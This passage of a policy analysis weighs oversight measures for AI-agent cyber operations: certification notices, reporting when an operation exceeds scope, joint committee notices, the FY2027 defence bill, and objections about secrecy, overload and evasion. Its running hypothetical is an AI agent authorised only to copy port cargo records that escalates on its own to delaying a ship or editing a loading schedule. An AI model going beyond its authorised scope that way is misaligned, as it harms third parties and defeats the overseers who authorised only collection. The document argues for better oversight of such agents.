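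Even a country like Australia might be able to adopt such a notice without changing its ban on reviewing operations, because a certificate concerns a tool and not a particular operation. The article does not mention this advantage. Congress has already enacted something similar. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving the directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must describe the system, the reasons and the expected duration. This requirement would not cover the port agent, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities.

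However, a certificate goes out of date when somebody changes the model, tools or instructions, and it cannot show what happened at hour 70.

Just Security proposes stricter reporting whenever an AI operation exceeds its parameters, restrictions or scope. The National Coordination Center, which already receives such reports from contractors, would pass them to the same congressional committees and publish as much as possible. This is the most useful proposal for an agent that shifts from spying to attacking on its own because, like the contractors' existing duty to stop and report, it applies however anyone classifies the step. The article limits the proposal to contractors, but it would work equally well for the NSA or Cyber Command.

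Canada has a partial precedent. If a fact in the application for a cyber operation changes significantly, CSE's chief must notify the minister as soon as feasible. If the minister agrees that the change is significant, the minister must notify NSIRA, or the Commissioner in the case of an intelligence authorisation. The rule would seem to apply if the application described only copying but the agent delayed a ship.

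A joint notice to the defense and intelligence committees would also address the problem of intelligence committees learning about military cyber operations too late. *The Bloody Nose* (2019), a law journal article on section 395, opens with a hypothetical in which a legal adviser's agency has supported such an operation and an intelligence committee staff member complains that nobody told the committee in time. Sending the section 395 notice only to the defense committees would not resolve that complaint.

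Congress could require a single notice to both the intelligence and armed services committees whenever an operation combines spying with attacking, or an agent moves from one to the other. Each committee would keep its own powers, and the notice would not count as an admission that the operation was legally an intelligence activity or a military one. It would still be unclear who could demand changes afterwards, since the committees might draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

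### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The annual defence authorisation bill is the obvious place for such amendments, since Congress used it to create most of the military notices. In July, Field (2026) compared the House version, H.R. 8800, with the Senate version, S. 4784, in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Both reflect an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and the Senate version in particular contains many reporting requirements.

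The provisions closest to this subject are the Senate committee's framework for military AI and a House section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems in cyberspace. A policy update alone would not give a committee notice of any operation. The House and Senate versions both predate the August memorandum on private companies, so any rule for that programme would have to be added later, by amendment or in negotiations between the two chambers.

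The bill was still unfinished on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to add protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations. As of early December 2026, no enacted version appears to be public. When it is, a lawyer should check it for changes to sections 394, 395 and 484, any definition of an AI agent, and notices about contractors' cyber operations.

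### Secrecy, delay, overload and empty compliance

Governments will object first that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Malik and colleagues reply that the notice need only confirm the internal review and give its conclusions, without the secret evidence. This answers only part of the objection, because their notice also names the targets, and the port's name may be the most sensitive fact in the file. A better reply is that the US committees already receive findings about covert action, which are at least as sensitive, and that a small group can receive the first notice when the danger is exceptional. Certification notices avoid most of the problem because they need not mention a target.

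The objection that notice would delay operations is weaker, because none of these proposals requires a committee's permission and an operation can start before the notice is written. The main burden is the time lawyers and operators spend preparing the notice, which matters most when they are also trying to stop a misbehaving agent. Sending a short factual report first and a legal analysis later would reduce that burden.

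Critics also worry that governments will hesitate to use AI for defence if they have to report each use. The 72-hour proposal therefore excludes purely defensive tools, but that line can be hard to draw. In Canada, NSIRA found that CSE had no threshold for distinguishing an active operation from a defensive one launched before a threat had materialised. The distinction mattered because the foreign minister must consent to an active operation but need only be consulted on a defensive one. An agent that breaks into a foreign server to prevent an attack can do as much damage as one sent to disrupt that server, so the exclusion should cover only agents that stay on networks their operators are entitled to defend.

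Overload is a more serious problem. Cyber Command's 8,000 missions in 2025 average about 32 per working day, and no committee could read that many notices carefully. But many missions are defensive, and many do not involve an autonomous agent. If 1 in 50 used an agent that could alter its target, the committees would receive 160 notices a year, or about three a week. Canada avoids overload by issuing very few authorisations, but each is so general that it gives little detail. A workable American rule might require one notice for each type of agent and mission, and a separate one each time an agent exceeded its scope in a way that altered its target.

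The last objection is that officials will comply formally without telling the committee anything useful. Malik and colleagues rely on closed-session questioning to prevent this. An official can easily write that somebody assessed the likely harm, but it is harder to keep up a false account when legislators ask who did the assessment, what that person read and which risks seemed acceptable. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested this in secret oversight. They also cite older research by McCubbins and Schwartz, who found that legislators prefer to wait for complaints because active inspection takes so much effort. With a dated notice, legislators would know where to look, but they would still have to investigate.

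An executive could also avoid the duty altogether. If notice is due only after officials formally determine who was in command, they can put off the determination. The paper proposes attaching the duty to the authorisation itself, which must exist before the agent can lawfully start. In the port example, even that would fail if officials could avoid giving notice by writing "collection" on the form, so the law should also require them to attach the list of permissions they gave the agent. A committee member could then see that an agent sent to copy cargo records can also edit the loading schedule, and ask why.
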